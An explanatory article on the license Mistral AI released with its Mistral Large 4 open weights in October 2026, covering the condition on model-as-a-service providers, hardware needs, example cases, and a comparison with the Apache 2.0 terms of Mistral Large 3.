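# The Mistral Large 4 license and its condition on model-as-a-service providers

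## The October 2026 release and the basics of model licensing

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model from Mistral AI, a Paris company. It takes in text and images and produces text. Mistral opened the model to the public as an online service on 6 October 2026. On 29 October it published the weights, the files needed to run the model independently, under its own Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified version of the MIT software license. Anyone may use, change and redistribute the model, commercially or not, with one exception. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a German account of the release, a company that runs a business offering models as a service, or whose affiliate runs one, needs a separate license from Mistral for any commercial use. This service-provider condition is in paragraph 2 of the license.

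Mistral Large 4 is so big that few organisations can run it on machines they already have. Others that want to use it usually buy access from a company that runs models for its customers, and the condition covers those companies. The condition would matter little for a small model, because many organisations could run it themselves.

### Weights and access

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights by small amounts until the model predicts text well, so the weights hold what the model learned. They are stored in files that can be copied like any others. Anyone with these files, suitable software and enough hardware can run the model without further contact with the developer.

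Many developers never release their models' weights. Their customers use the model through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request over the internet to the developer's machines and receives the answer, and the customer pays by the amount of text, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. The developer decides which requests to refuse, and can change the price, replace the model or switch it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer may also sell API access, as Mistral does, but customers do not have to rely on that access.

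*Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (Dotson, 2026) explains that companies with sensitive data can run the model on their own hardware, inside their own firewalls, without exposing the data to a cloud company or anyone else. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, told Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, that a security team can build its defences on a downloadable model without fearing that the maker will suddenly retire it. Mistral made a similar case when it announced the preview, arguing that losing access to a model during a cyberattack is itself a security problem. Mistral has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the underlying point is sound, since no developer can recall a file that other people have already copied.

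The developer cannot repair the copies either. Since the preview, Mistral has noticed that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and it plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. People who run their own copy will get the improvement only if they install a newer version, as KIberblick pointed out. Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's safety training with some further training, a risk that *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) raised about this release ("le Chonk" is Mistral's nickname for the model). Publication therefore ends most of the developer's technical control over the model, and the remaining control is legal and depends on the license.

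### What a license does

A license is a rights holder's permission for others to use a work in specified ways, under specified conditions. The permission covers only people who keep to the conditions, and the rights holder can sue anyone who breaks them. The MIT license, one of the least restrictive, lets anyone use, change and resell the work as long as copies keep the license notice. Lawyers and programmers call such licenses permissive. Apache 2.0, which Mistral has used for many of its models, is also permissive.

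Not every downloadable model comes on such terms. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article from a French site that checks claims about AI, compared the licenses in Mistral's own catalogue in early October. Several models carried Apache 2.0, while a speech model, Voxtral TTS, carried a Creative Commons license that bans commercial use. People commonly call both kinds "open", and the weights of both can be downloaded. A business could build a product on the Apache 2.0 models but would infringe if it built one on Voxtral TTS. "Open source" is a narrower term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, applies it only to work that people may use for any purpose without asking permission.

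License terms usually also apply to a model's derivatives, which other people make by further training or compressing the released weights. Unsloth, a firm that specialises in compressing large models to fit on smaller machines, has published a set of compressed versions called *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF* on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish weights. The set has the same license label as the original, so downloading Unsloth's files instead of Mistral's does not free a company from Mistral's terms.

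Nothing in the model files checks who is running them, so a license works only as far as people respect it or the rights holder finds out that they haven't. A rule against certain private uses would be hard to enforce, because those uses happen on machines that Mistral never sees. A condition on companies that sell access to the model is much easier to enforce, because they have to advertise it.

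### From preview to download

The public preview of 6 October offered only API access. "Weights drop end of this month," Mistral wrote in the announcement. Until then, the company planned to test the model with security firms, other vetted partners and state authorities, who received a version with reduced moderation and stronger cybersecurity abilities. It also kept training the model.

For those three weeks, Mistral described the model as open but had published no terms for using the weights. Its documentation labeled the model "Public Preview" and "Open". When Le Recul looked at the technical details on 9 October, the columns for the weights and the license both read "Coming soon". Every other open model in the catalogue had a named license, while Mistral Large 4 had only the word "OPEN", although the announcement had used "open-weight" or "open weights" six times. Le Recul criticized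 press coverage for treating a promise of openness, on unknown conditions, as openness already delivered. It did not accuse Mistral of hiding anything, since the company had published its timetable.

Mistral released its previous flagship, Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0. On the day of the Large 4 preview, however, Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, told VentureBeat readers to expect a custom Mistral license and gave 27 October as the planned date for the weights. On its pricing page, in a passage that Le Recul reproduced, Mistral stated that its open-weight models were under Apache 2.0 for research and individual use, but that commercial deployments needed a license from Mistral. That could not be accurate for models that really were under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use by anyone, and it did not settle which license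 would apply to Large 4.

Mistral published the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days after the date Franzen had given and within the month it had promised. They differ from the weights behind the original preview because Mistral had put the model through three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. The license came out with the files, and KIberblick found it more generous than many people had feared. According to Maier, Mistral's own model card (the description that accompanies the files) ranks the model first among Western open-weight models and behind the leading Chinese ones.

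### Why the model's size matters

Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only about 49 billion of them for each token. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that much of the network consists of parallel blocks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model picks 4 of 128 experts for each token and adds one that handles every token, as Maier describes. Some accounts give 52 billion active parameters, and the name of the files on Hugging Face includes "A52B". *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026), CodeReport Global's guide for developers, explains from the model card that the larger figure includes the embedding and output layers, which turn tokens into numbers at the start and back into tokens at the end.

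A model's total and active parameter counts determine different hardware requirements. rgb.ir's *Mistral Large 3* explains this for the previous model, which has 675 billion parameters in total and 41 billion active. The active parameters determine how much computing each token takes. The total determines how much memory the operator needs, because the next token may use any of the experts, so all of the weights have to be loaded. rgb.ir warns that a buyer who sees only the smaller number will order the wrong hardware. Mistral Large 4 needs roughly the computing of a 50-billion-parameter model for each token and the memory of a model twenty times larger.

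The amount of memory the weights need depends on how precisely the files store each number. CodeReport Global calculates that they would fill about 2.1 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common precision, about 1.05 terabytes at the one byte used in Mistral's standard release, and about 525 gigabytes at the roughly half a byte used in its compressed release. These figures exclude the working memory needed for each conversation, which grows with the length of the text.

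No single chip holds that much, so operators split the model across several GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. According to documentation for SGLang, a program for running models, the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs and the compressed version needs four GB300s. KIberblick cites this documentation by way of the news site The Decoder. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) also gives four GPUs for the compressed version, but names the B200 or the B300. Four looks like a minimum, since an example configuration from Hugging Face, which CodeReport Global describes, uses eight GPUs for the compressed version. That configuration also limits the text the model can consider to 131,072 tokens, an eighth of the advertised maximum, and the number of simultaneous requests to 16.

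Heavier compression lets the model run on a high-end desktop computer but makes it less accurate. The smallest version in Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model locally, takes up 233 gigabytes and should fit on a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory. In Unsloth's tests, this version's first choice for the next token matched the original's about 91 percent of the time. A 605-gigabyte version matched it about 98 percent of the time but needs about 630 gigabytes of memory. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since two different words may work equally well. But an answer can run to thousands of tokens, and with about nine mismatches per hundred, the small version's text will soon differ from what the original would have written. The small version may be adequate for an experiment, but a company choosing the model for its quality has less reason to accept it.

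### Three ways to use the model

An organisation can self-host Mistral Large 4, which means running it for its own purposes, whether or not the machines are in its own building. Mistral advertises its models for use on the customer's premises, in a private section of a cloud provider's data center, or on Mistral's own cloud. In the first two cases, the organisation loads the weights itself or has someone set them up, and it keeps control of its data. It also has to pay for enough GPUs to hold the whole model, however little its staff use it, because the weights take up the same amount of memory for twenty employees who each ask one question an hour as for a large number of customers.

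Mistral's API removes that burden. KIberblick reports that the price after the release was $0.70 per million tokens of input and $2.10 per million tokens of output, so customers with little work pay little. API customers never handle the weights, so they don't need a license to them. They are instead subject to the terms of Mistral's online service, and they again depend on the developer.

The remaining possibility is a host, a company that loads the weights on its own machines and sells access to them. As with the developer's own API, customers can pay by the token and don't have to buy hardware. Hosts can afford to offer this because many customers share each set of GPUs and together cover the cost of holding a trillion parameters in memory. If a model has a permissive license, any number of hosts can offer it, and a customer unhappy with one can switch to another without changing models.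 KIberblick concludes that for most teams, running Mistral Large 4 independently means finding a data center or a host.

The choice of route also determines who needs permission. A user who self-hosts needs it, and the Mistral license grants most users what they need without a request. If the user goes through a host, the host needs permission because it copies and runs the weights for money, and it must reach an agreement with Mistral before it can sell anything. A team that cannot buy eight GPUs can still self-host by renting them and loading the model itself, if it has people who can run such a system and enough work to justify the rent.

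## What the Mistral Large 4 license permits and forbids

The Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License (MEOW) is short. Its acronym matches the model's nickname, since "chonk" is internet slang for a very large cat, as Maier explains. *仏ミストラル、最大AI「Mistral Large 4」の重みを公開 1兆パラメーター、商用利用も可* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, lists two conditions in the license: a requirement to keep the copyright notice and permission text, and the service-provider condition.

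KIberblick describes the same two conditions, with more detail on the second. Both articles paraphrase the license, one in Japanese and the other in German. The only phrases KIberblick quotes in English are "Model as a Service" and "meaningful control over the inputs", so questions that depend on the exact wording of other passages are hard to settle from these accounts.

### The permission and the notice

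The standard MIT license, which was written for software, contains only the permission, the duty to keep the notice, and a disclaimer of any warranty. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), for the coding model Devstral 2, had already adapted it to weights. It let anyone who obtained the weights and their documentation "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies of them, unless their company exceeded a revenue cap, which the Large 4 license does not have.

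The Large 4 license permits the same main activities, and KIberblick lists further training among them. For example, a consultancy could train the model further on insurance documents and sell the resulting files to insurers without asking Mistral or sharing the revenue, as long as neither it nor an affiliate sold access to models.

The duty to keep the notice applies to copies, so many users will never have to act on it. A company that runs the model on its own servers gives nobody a copy, even if thousands of customers use a product built on it. If it ships the weights to customers on a preloaded machine, it has to include the notice. Recipients can also learn about the service-provider condition from the notice, because the condition is part of the permission text.

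Mistral AI's older and much longer Research License required more. Anyone who distributed a model under that license had to include a "Notice" file with a prescribed sentence. If they had modified the model, they had to say so prominently. They could add their own terms to a derivative, but Mistral's original model stayed under Mistral's terms.

Neither account of the Large 4 license mentions a comparable rule about the terms for derivatives. Under an ordinary MIT license, programmers may put their own additions under other terms, while the original code stays under MIT. Additions to a model are harder to separate from the original, because further training usually changes the weights that Mistral released. Someone who publishes a complete fine-tuned version of Large 4 is also publishing Mistral's work, and has to pass on Mistral's conditions with it. An adapter, a small file of extra weights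 that a user loads on top of the original model, is easier to separate because its maker can distribute it without Mistral's weights. The user still needs a copy of Large 4 to use the adapter, and Mistral's permission for that copy.

### Who needs a separate license

Paragraph 2 covers any commercial use by a company with a model-as-a-service business, not only the sale of access to this model.

Suppose a software company sells an accounting program and also sells API access to models from several other developers. According to KIberblick, the company needs an agreement with Mistral to use Large 4 for sorting receipts in the accounting program, even if its API customers never get access to Large 4. A competitor that sold only accounting software could use Large 4 this way without asking for permission.

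Maier describes a narrower condition, under which a company needs a separate license if it offers "the model" as a service. The accounting program could then use Large 4 without one. The wider version is better supported. KIberblick and 日本時事新聞 go through the paragraph in some detail, and both start from the kind of business a company runs, while Maier covers the condition in one sentence of a review that is mostly about performance.

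The reference to affiliates widens the condition further. An affiliate is usually a company under the same ownership or control, such as a parent, a subsidiary or another subsidiary of the same parent. A group therefore cannot avoid the condition simply by putting its hosting business and its other products into separate subsidiaries. A supermarket chain with no technology business might still need a license because its parent also owns a cloud company. Neither account defines "affiliate", so it is unclear how large a shareholding creates the link, or whether a joint venture counts.

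A company's position under the license can also change while it is using the model. If a cloud company bought a small legal-software firm that uses Large 4, the firm would gain an affiliate with a model-as-a-service business. It would then need Mistral's agreement to continue using the model commercially, even though its product had not changed. Neither account mentions a grace period for this, so a buyer would be wise to check whether a firm uses Large 4 before completing the purchase.

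Whether a company needs a license does not depend on its size. KIberblick points out that Mistral, unlike Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, set no revenue threshold. A host with two employees therefore needs a license, as the largest cloud companies do, but a car manufacturer with billions in revenue does not need one if no company in its group sells access to models.

A host has to negotiate the separate license with Mistral. The accounts give no price or criteria for it, and nothing in them indicates that Mistral has to offer one. In the Devstral 2 license, Mistral reserved the decision to its "sole discretion". A host that plans to offer Large 4 therefore can't assume that it will get permission, or the same terms as a competitor.

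### What counts as model as a service

According to KIberblick, a company provides a model as a service when third parties access the model through an API or a hosted endpoint (a network address to which software sends requests) and have meaningful control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data. "Third parties" would ordinarily mean people and companies outside the provider, but it is unclear from the accounts whether the term includes other companies in the same group.

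The inputs are whatever the customer sends to the model, including questions, documents, images, and standing instructions on how to behave. "Parameters" is more ambiguous, because the word commonly refers to a model's weights. Here it probably means the settings a customer can choose for each request, such as Large 4's three-level setting for how much it reasons before answering. 日本時事新聞 translates the word as the Japanese for "settings". Control over training data would cover a service in which the host trains a customized version of the model on examples that customers upload.

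KIberblick joins the three items with "or", so control over any one of them appears to be enough. Nearly every AI product gives its customers some control over the inputs. For example, someone who uploads a letter for translation chooses what the model will read. If any influence were sufficient, the definition would cover most AI software, so its scope depends largely on the word "meaningful" and on two exclusions.

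The definition of model as a service has two exclusions, one for products that have the model built into particular functions and one for companies that merely forward requests to models that someone else runs. These exclusions help determine which companies are model-as-a-service providers, but they don't seem to give a provider any extra permission. In the accounting example, the receipt feature doesn't make the company a provider, but its API business does, so it needs a license for the receipt feature too.

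It is also unclear which models count. The more likely reading is that hosting any model meets the definition, even if the company does not yet host Mistral Large 4. KIberblick concludes that the condition affects every provider of model hosting, and its description of the forwarding exclusion refers to "models" in general. In 日本時事新聞's account, the company has to get its license before it uses Large 4 commercially, which suggests that its business may already exist. However, KIberblick's German paraphrase of the definition refers to third parties having access to "the model". If the license means only Large 4 here, a cloud company that hosts other models would not meet the definition until it began hosting this one, and Maier's narrower description would be close to right. A company with a lot of money at stake would want to check the English text on this point.

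### Seven cases

The table applies these rules to seven possible users. Neither the user nor any affiliate has a model-as-a-service business unless the case involves one.

| Use of Mistral Large 4 | Separate license needed? | Clear or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| A bank runs a coding assistant for its own staff | No | Clear |
| A legal-software company builds the model into fixed functions | No | Clear |
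| A company sells a chat product in which customers can type anything | Depends on how much control they have | Doubtful |
| A start-up sells API access to a fine-tuned derivative | Yes | Clear |
| A router forwards requests to hosts | No | Clear |
| A contractor runs the model on a client's machines | Probably not | Doubtful |
| A cloud company that sells access to other models uses this one only internally | Possibly | Doubtful |

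KIberblick uses an internal coding assistant as an example of a use that needs no license. At a bank, for example, the programmers control everything they send to the model, but they are not third parties. The bank would need a license if another company in its group sold access to models. Mistral is also trying to attract banks as customers. Its release announcement includes endorsements from Crédit Agricole and La Banque Postale, 日本時事新聞 reports.

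The legal-software product might have one button that summarizes a contract and another that lists missing clauses. The customer chooses which contract to upload, but the software company writes the instructions that determine what the model does with it. The exclusion for built-in functions describes this kind of product. KIberblick adds that customers must not have free access to the model. If the company added a box where lawyers could ask the model anything, its product would start to resemble the chat product.

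The chat product is hard to classify because its customers decide what to ask and can use the model for almost any purpose, which on a literal reading is meaningful control over the inputs. The seller could reply that customers control only part of the input, since the seller adds its own instructions to every conversation, chooses which documents the model can use, fixes the settings and blocks some subjects. It could also argue that a chat window for people is different from an API or endpoint that other companies connect their software to. Mistral could answer that the window is the visible part of a hosted endpoint.

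KIberblick found that the license does not define when free prompting becomes meaningful control, and advises companies building such products to ask Mistral first. An assistant on a railway's website that answers only questions about trains and tickets has a good claim to the exclusion, even if passengers can type whatever they like, because it performs a particular function. A general assistant that writes essays, analyzes spreadsheets and produces code on request has a much weaker claim. Letting customers replace the seller's standing instructions, choose the reasoning level or connect their own software would weaken it further, because the product would then offer most of what an API offers.

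The start-up with an API clearly meets the definition, because its customers connect through the API and decide what to send. Training the weights further does not exempt it, even if it argues that it is now selling its own model. It had to use Large 4 to make the derivative, and doing so for a commercial product was already a commercial use by a company with a model-as-a-service business. In the Devstral 2 license, Mistral AI made this explicit by applying the revenue restriction to "any derivatives, modifications, or combined works", whoever supplied them. The accounts don't report a similar sentence for Large 4, but only Mistral's license can give the start-up permission to use Mistral's part of the derivative.

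The same start-up could sell the derivative as a download if it did not also run an API business. It would only have to include the notice with the files, but its customers would need enough hardware to run the model themselves.

A router gives customers one account for many companies' models. OpenRouter, for example, already offers Mistral Large 4. The router forwards each request to a company that runs the model and then returns the answer. The exclusion for forwarding covers this, but a company that only forwards requests doesn't need a copy of the weights anyway. The exclusion is more useful to a router that also wants to run Large 4 itself, perhaps to sort its own support emails. Without the exclusion, its routing might count as a model-as-a-service business, and it would then need a license to use Large 4 even for those emails. The host that receives the forwarded requests needs Mistral's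 permission in either case.

The contractor's position depends on what it is selling. If a client downloads the weights and pays a contractor to install them, the client is the one using the model, and the license permits it to do so directly. The contractor could even supply the copy, since it may pass the weights on with the notice. The contractor's position is less clear if it also operates the system for a monthly fee, because the client is then a third party with full control over the inputs, reaching the model through an endpoint the contractor manages. But the client owns or rents the machines and holds the weights, so it could dismiss the contractor and keep the model. The contractor is selling labor, and calling that "model as a service" would strain the term's ordinary meaning.

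Mistral appears to welcome at least some of this work. Its release announcement includes a statement from Booz Allen, a consulting firm, praising the chance to adapt the model to client environments with strict rules on where data may be kept. This is limited evidence about the license, because Booz Allen may have its own agreement with Mistral. A contractor that ran the model on its own machines and gave the client an endpoint would fit the definition much more closely. A large consulting firm also needs to check its affiliates, because if it or any affiliate sells access to models, the firm would need a license even for simple installation work.

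The two accounts seem to contradict themselves on whether a cloud company needs a license to use Large 4 only internally. KIberblick writes that a model-as-a-service company needs a license for any commercial use, but also that internal use is free anyway. 日本時事新聞 likewise states that the condition does not apply when a company uses the model only internally. Taken alone, the statements about internal use imply that a cloud company could give Large 4 to its programmers without asking Mistral.

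In both articles, however, the statement about internal use comes directly after the exclusions from the definition. It may mean only that internal use does not make a company a model-as-a-service provider, because no third party has access. That would be enough for the bank but would not help a cloud company that already sells access to other models. 日本時事新聞's summary of the rule contrasts companies that build the model into their internal systems with cloud companies that rent it out. A cloud company that only uses the model internally fits neither description.

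Neither article defines "commercial". Their accounts would be consistent if internal use never counted as commercial, but programmers at a cloud company who use Large 4 to write software that the company sells are using it commercially in the ordinary sense. The company would also be free to proceed if "model as a service" meant only hosting Large 4 itself, though that reading is less likely. Since the question remains open, the safe course is to get a written answer from Mistral.

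### Non-commercial hosting and other uses

Paragraph 2 requires a license only for commercial use, so it appears to allow noncommercial hosting. A university could run Large 4 and give researchers elsewhere free access, even though they would be third parties with full control over the inputs. This could matter for Open Math OS, which Maier describes as a research workspace from the SAIR Foundation where mathematicians and AI agents work together on proofs. The workspace has added Large 4 for approved teams. If the foundation runs the weights itself and has no commercial purpose, it should not need a separate license.

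Hosting Large 4 for free may still count as commercial. A cloud company that offered a free trial to attract paying customers, for example, would have an obvious commercial purpose. A university that charged outside researchers just enough to cover its electricity would be a harder case, because the answer could depend on whether "commercial" requires a profit or only a payment.

Neither account reports any restriction on the model's outputs. The permission covers the weights, and 日本時事新聞 counts only two conditions, neither of which concerns the use of the text or code the model produces. A company can therefore publish or sell the outputs without crediting Mistral. It can also use them to train another model, a practice called distillation that some developers prohibit. The new model would not contain Mistral's weights, so it would be hard to treat it as a copy of Large 4. A model-as-a-service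 company would still need permission to run Large 4 to produce training data for a commercial model.

The license also appears to have no list of forbidden uses, such as cyberattacks or surveillance, since such a list would be a third condition. Laws against those activities still apply. Mistral does use individual contracts, rather than the public license, to restrict a special version of the model for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. 日本時事新聞 reports that Orange Cyberdefense and other companies can preview this version only after strict vetting and under contractual safeguards.

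### Termination and governing law

Neither the standard MIT license nor the Devstral 2 license has a termination clause, and the accounts of the Large 4 license don't mention one. A user who breaks a condition acts outside the permission from that moment, even if Mistral has sent no warning. It is less clear whether a user who later complies, for example by shutting down an unlicensed API, regains the permission automatically. Longer licenses often settle this with a notice period and a deadline for correcting the breach.

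Because the license has no termination clause, it is also somewhat unclear whether Mistral could withdraw the permission from people who have kept to the conditions. Apache 2.0's copyright permission is expressly perpetual and irrevocable, but the MIT license contains neither word. Developers have still relied on MIT for decades as though it were permanent, and a company that had built products on Large 4 would have strong arguments against a sudden withdrawal. Mistral could certainly release a later version of the model under different terms.

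The accounts also don't mention a governing-law clause, which would name the country whose law applies, or a clause that names a court. The MIT and Devstral 2 licenses have neither. If Mistral, a French company, had a dispute with an American host that served customers in Japan, the parties might first have to argue about which court should hear the case and which country's law applies. The outcome could affect what "meaningful control" means, because countries have different rules for interpreting unclear terms. In many places, a court that can't resolve an ambiguity in a standard contract reads it against the party that wrote it. That rule would favor the maker of a chat product over Mistral, but the maker would have to go through a lawsuit to benefit.

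## Mistral Large 3 and the other Apache 2.0 releases

Mistral released Mistral Large 3, the model that Large 4 replaced, under Apache 2.0 on 2 December 2025. That license lets any host sell access to the model without asking Mistral, so hosts don't have to work out whether they count as model-as-a-service businesses. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), Large 3 was the company's most capable model to date and ranked sixth among open models on LMArena, a public leaderboard.

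Mistral released the weights in two versions, both under Apache 2.0. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the instruct version was further trained to follow instructions. A company that wants to shape a model's behavior from an early stage would start from the base version.

Large 3 was already too big for most organisations' own machines. Its model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*, lists a full server of Nvidia H200 or B200 GPUs for the standard version and a server of older H100s or A100s for a compressed one. Many users therefore needed a host, and the Apache 2.0 license let them choose any that offered the model.

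### From Mistral 7B to Mistral Small 4

Mistral used Apache 2.0 from its first release. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) announced that the model "can be used without restrictions." Three months later, Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) presented Mixtral 8x7B as the strongest open-weight model with a permissive license. Mistral also contributed code to vLLM, an open-source program for running models, so that others could run Mixtral efficiently. This work helped potential competitors, because Mistral was already selling access to Mixtral through its own API, then in beta.

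| Apache 2.0 release | Date | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7.3 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 billion |
| Mistral Small 3 | January 2025 | 24 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | 119 billion |

The table leaves out many smaller and specialised models, and Mistral released other models under restricted licenses during the same years. A 2025 list in Mistral AI's *Model weights* puts ten models or model families under Apache 2.0, but puts Mistral Large, the predecessor of Large 3, under the Mistral Research License. Ministral 8B was also under the research license, even though the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, with about 141 billion parameters, was under Apache 2.0.

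In its January 2025 announcement, *Mistral Small 3*, Mistral AI renewed its promise to release general-purpose models under Apache 2.0 and said it would gradually move away from its research license. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog post on the release, called the change important because businesses had needed to negotiate a commercial license for the previous Small models.

The December 2025 releases fit that plan. Mistral released Large 3 and three new Ministral models under Apache 2.0, including an 8-billion-parameter model the same size as one it had previously restricted. In March 2026 it released Small 4 under the same license, which *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (Mistral AI, 2026) describes as "continuing our commitment to open, accessible, and customizable AI."

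Seven months later, Mistral released Large 4 under a different license. The 2025 commitment seems to cover Large 4, since Mistral's documentation describes Large 3 as a general-purpose model and names Large 4 as its replacement. But the commitment was a policy statement in a blog post, and the Apache license on one model doesn't give anyone a right to the next model on the same terms.

### What Apache 2.0 permits and requires

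The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes free software, wrote *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) so that other developers could also use it for their own work. The license lets anyone copy, change, distribute and sublicense the work without paying. It does not limit use to particular purposes or treat commercial users differently, so running a model for paying customers is as acceptable as running it for research.

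A separate clause of Apache 2.0 covers patents. A developer who licensed only the copyright in a work could still sue users over a patent on a method the work uses. Apache 2.0 prevents this by having every contributor license the patents that its own contribution necessarily infringes, either alone or in combination with the work it was submitted to. For Large 3, this would include any Mistral patent that people could not avoid infringing when they ran the model as released. It might not include a Mistral patent on a faster way of running models, if a host added that method later. The clause does not cover patents held by anyone who did not contribute to the work.

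The patent license ends for anyone who files a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent. This discourages users from suing one another over patents. If a host held a patent on a method of choosing between experts and sued a rival for running Large 3, the host would lose its license to Mistral's patents on the model on the day it filed. It would keep the copyright license, so it could continue to run Large 3 unless doing so infringed one of Mistral's patents.

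Apache 2.0 treats companies under common control as a single licensee, so a lawsuit by a subsidiary can end its parent's patent license. Apache 2.0 defines control as the power to direct a company's management, ownership of at least half its shares, or beneficial ownership. The accounts of the Large 4 license do not include a comparable definition of an affiliate.

The main duties under Apache 2.0 apply to people who distribute copies. They must include the license, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and pass on the attributions in a "NOTICE" file if the original has one. They must also mark the files they changed, which tells recipients of a fine-tuned model that it differs from Mistral's release.

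Distributors may license their own changes, or a whole derivative, under different terms. A company could train Large 3 on medical records and sell the resulting weights under a license that prohibits resale. The buyers would have to obey that license, but anyone could still download the original Large 3 from Mistral and use it under Apache 2.0. Apache 2.0 also doesn't require anyone to publish their changes. The Apache Software Foundation's *Frequent Questions about Apache Licensing* explains that people may sell modified software, give it away or keep it to themselves, as long as they comply with the license for the original part.

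Apache 2.0 gives no general permission to use Mistral's trademarks. A host can say that it offers Mistral Large 3, since it needs the name to describe the model's origin, but it can't present its service as Mistral's own. Mistral also gives no warranty. If a distributor promises its customers support or compensation, it does so at its own risk and has to protect Mistral from any resulting claims.

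Mistral's phrase "without restrictions" was therefore slightly too strong, though it was close to accurate for a company that runs the model without distributing copies.

### How the plain MIT license differs

The unmodified MIT license would also have let hosts sell access to Large 4. The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* grants permission to "deal in the Software without restriction", on the sole condition that users keep the notice. Hosts need a separate license only because of the paragraph Mistral added.

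Distributors have fewer obligations under the MIT license than under Apache 2.0, since they don't have to mark changed files or pass on a separate notice file. But the MIT license doesn't mention patents, and lawyers disagree about whether its permission covers them. The Open Source Initiative's *Patents and Open Source* warns that no court has settled the question, so a developer could argue that it never licensed its patents. The user would then have to show that the license implied permission to use them, and the outcome could vary by country.

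The article *Why so little love for the patent grant in the MIT License?* argues instead that the MIT License's right to deal in software "without restriction" directly includes patent rights, so there is no need to look for an implied permission. This reading is reasonable, since permission to copy a program is of little use to someone who can't lawfully run it. Users of Apache 2.0 software don't have to rely on this reading, because that license expressly grants patent rights.

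The same uncertainty may affect Large 4. Neither KIberblick nor 日本時事新聞 reports a patent clause in its license, and Mistral AI included none in the modified MIT license for Devstral 2. So a company that moves from Large 3 to Large 4 may give up an express patent license, even if it has no hosting business. How much it would lose depends on whether Mistral has any patents that the model uses.

Mistral could have added its condition to Apache 2.0 instead, but it could not have called the result an Apache license. The Apache Software Foundation lets people modify the license's text only if they remove "Apache" from the name, and it specifically rejects names such as "Apache License with such-and-such clause".

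### One host under both licenses

A small company in Lyon that rents GPUs and sells API access to a dozen models could offer Large 3 by downloading the weights, loading them on a suitable server and connecting them to its billing system. It could set any price. Mistral charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens at release, and the company could charge less if its costs were lower. It could also offer a version it had trained further for French law.

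The host pays Mistral nothing and does not have to report how many customers it has. The duties for distributors don't apply because customers receive answers rather than weights, but they would apply if the host let a customer download the French-law version. Even if Mistral disliked the competition, it could not end the arrangement for that reason, because the copyright license is irrevocable for a host that keeps to its terms.

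Before a host can offer Large 4, it has to agree on a price and any other terms with Mistral, which sells access to the same model and can refuse. Until they agree, the host can't safely promise the model to customers or rent extra GPUs for it. Even a trial run to measure operating costs might count as commercial use. If Mistral agrees, the host's right to keep offering the model will depend on the contract, including how long it lasts and whether Mistral can end it early.

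A company that already offers Large 3 as a service is probably a model-as-a-service provider, so it would need permission even to use Large 4 in an unrelated product.

An insurance company that only wants a model for its own staff can use Mistral Large 3 or Large 4 on almost the same terms. It can download either model, run it on its own or rented machines, and train it further on its claims files without paying a fee or asking permission. KIberblick gives internal document search as an example of a use of Large 4 that needs no separate license. The only extra check with Large 4 is whether an affiliate sells access to models, which does not matter under Apache 2.0.

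### Who offered Large 3, and how they described it

In its announcement of Large 3, Mistral AI called the model "one of the best permissive open weight models in the world", but it also used "open-source" freely and promised users the transparency of open-source models. Mistral called Large 4 "fully open-weight". That is accurate in that anyone can download the files, but the term doesn't specify whether a host may sell access to the model.

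Microsoft went further when it announced that Large 3 was available on Azure, calling it the "strongest fully open model developed outside of China". It told customers that they could fine-tune the model freely, move the weights to their own machines and build commercial applications "without attribution requirements". The attribution claim is correct for customers who use the model through Microsoft's service, but anyone who distributes the weights has to keep the notices. "Fully open" is also doubtful if it covers more than the license. The European Open Source AI Index, a database of what developers disclose about their models, found no information about the data Mistral used to train or fine-tune Large 3.

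Microsoft had a reason to praise the model because it was selling access to it. It charged the same prices as Mistral, $0.50 for input and $1.50 for output, although Apache 2.0 allowed it to set different ones.

Other companies offered the new models on the first day. Alongside Microsoft, Mistral AI listed Amazon Bedrock, IBM watsonx, Modal, Fireworks and Together AI, as well as OpenRouter, which forwards requests, and Unsloth, which compresses models. The list covered the whole Mistral 3 family, so some of the companies may not have run Large 3 that day. Mistral expected Nvidia to follow soon, and Nvidia's *mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* later described the model as ready for commercial use and not developed by Nvidia.

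Hosts that offer a model on its release day have usually worked with the developer beforehand, so the list doesn't show how many would have offered Large 3 without Mistral's help. Some may have had contracts with Mistral for other reasons. Apache 2.0 made such contracts optional, so a host with no ties to Mistral could start offering the model right after its release.

The permission is especially useful once Mistral stops offering a model itself. Mistral removed Mixtral 8x7B from its API in March 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Mixtral 8x7B*. Hugging Face, which distributes weights and also rents out machines with models already installed, still listed it in 2026. Its *Model Catalog* also offered Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x22B and three other Apache-licensed Mistral models, each with a price and a recommended set of GPUs.

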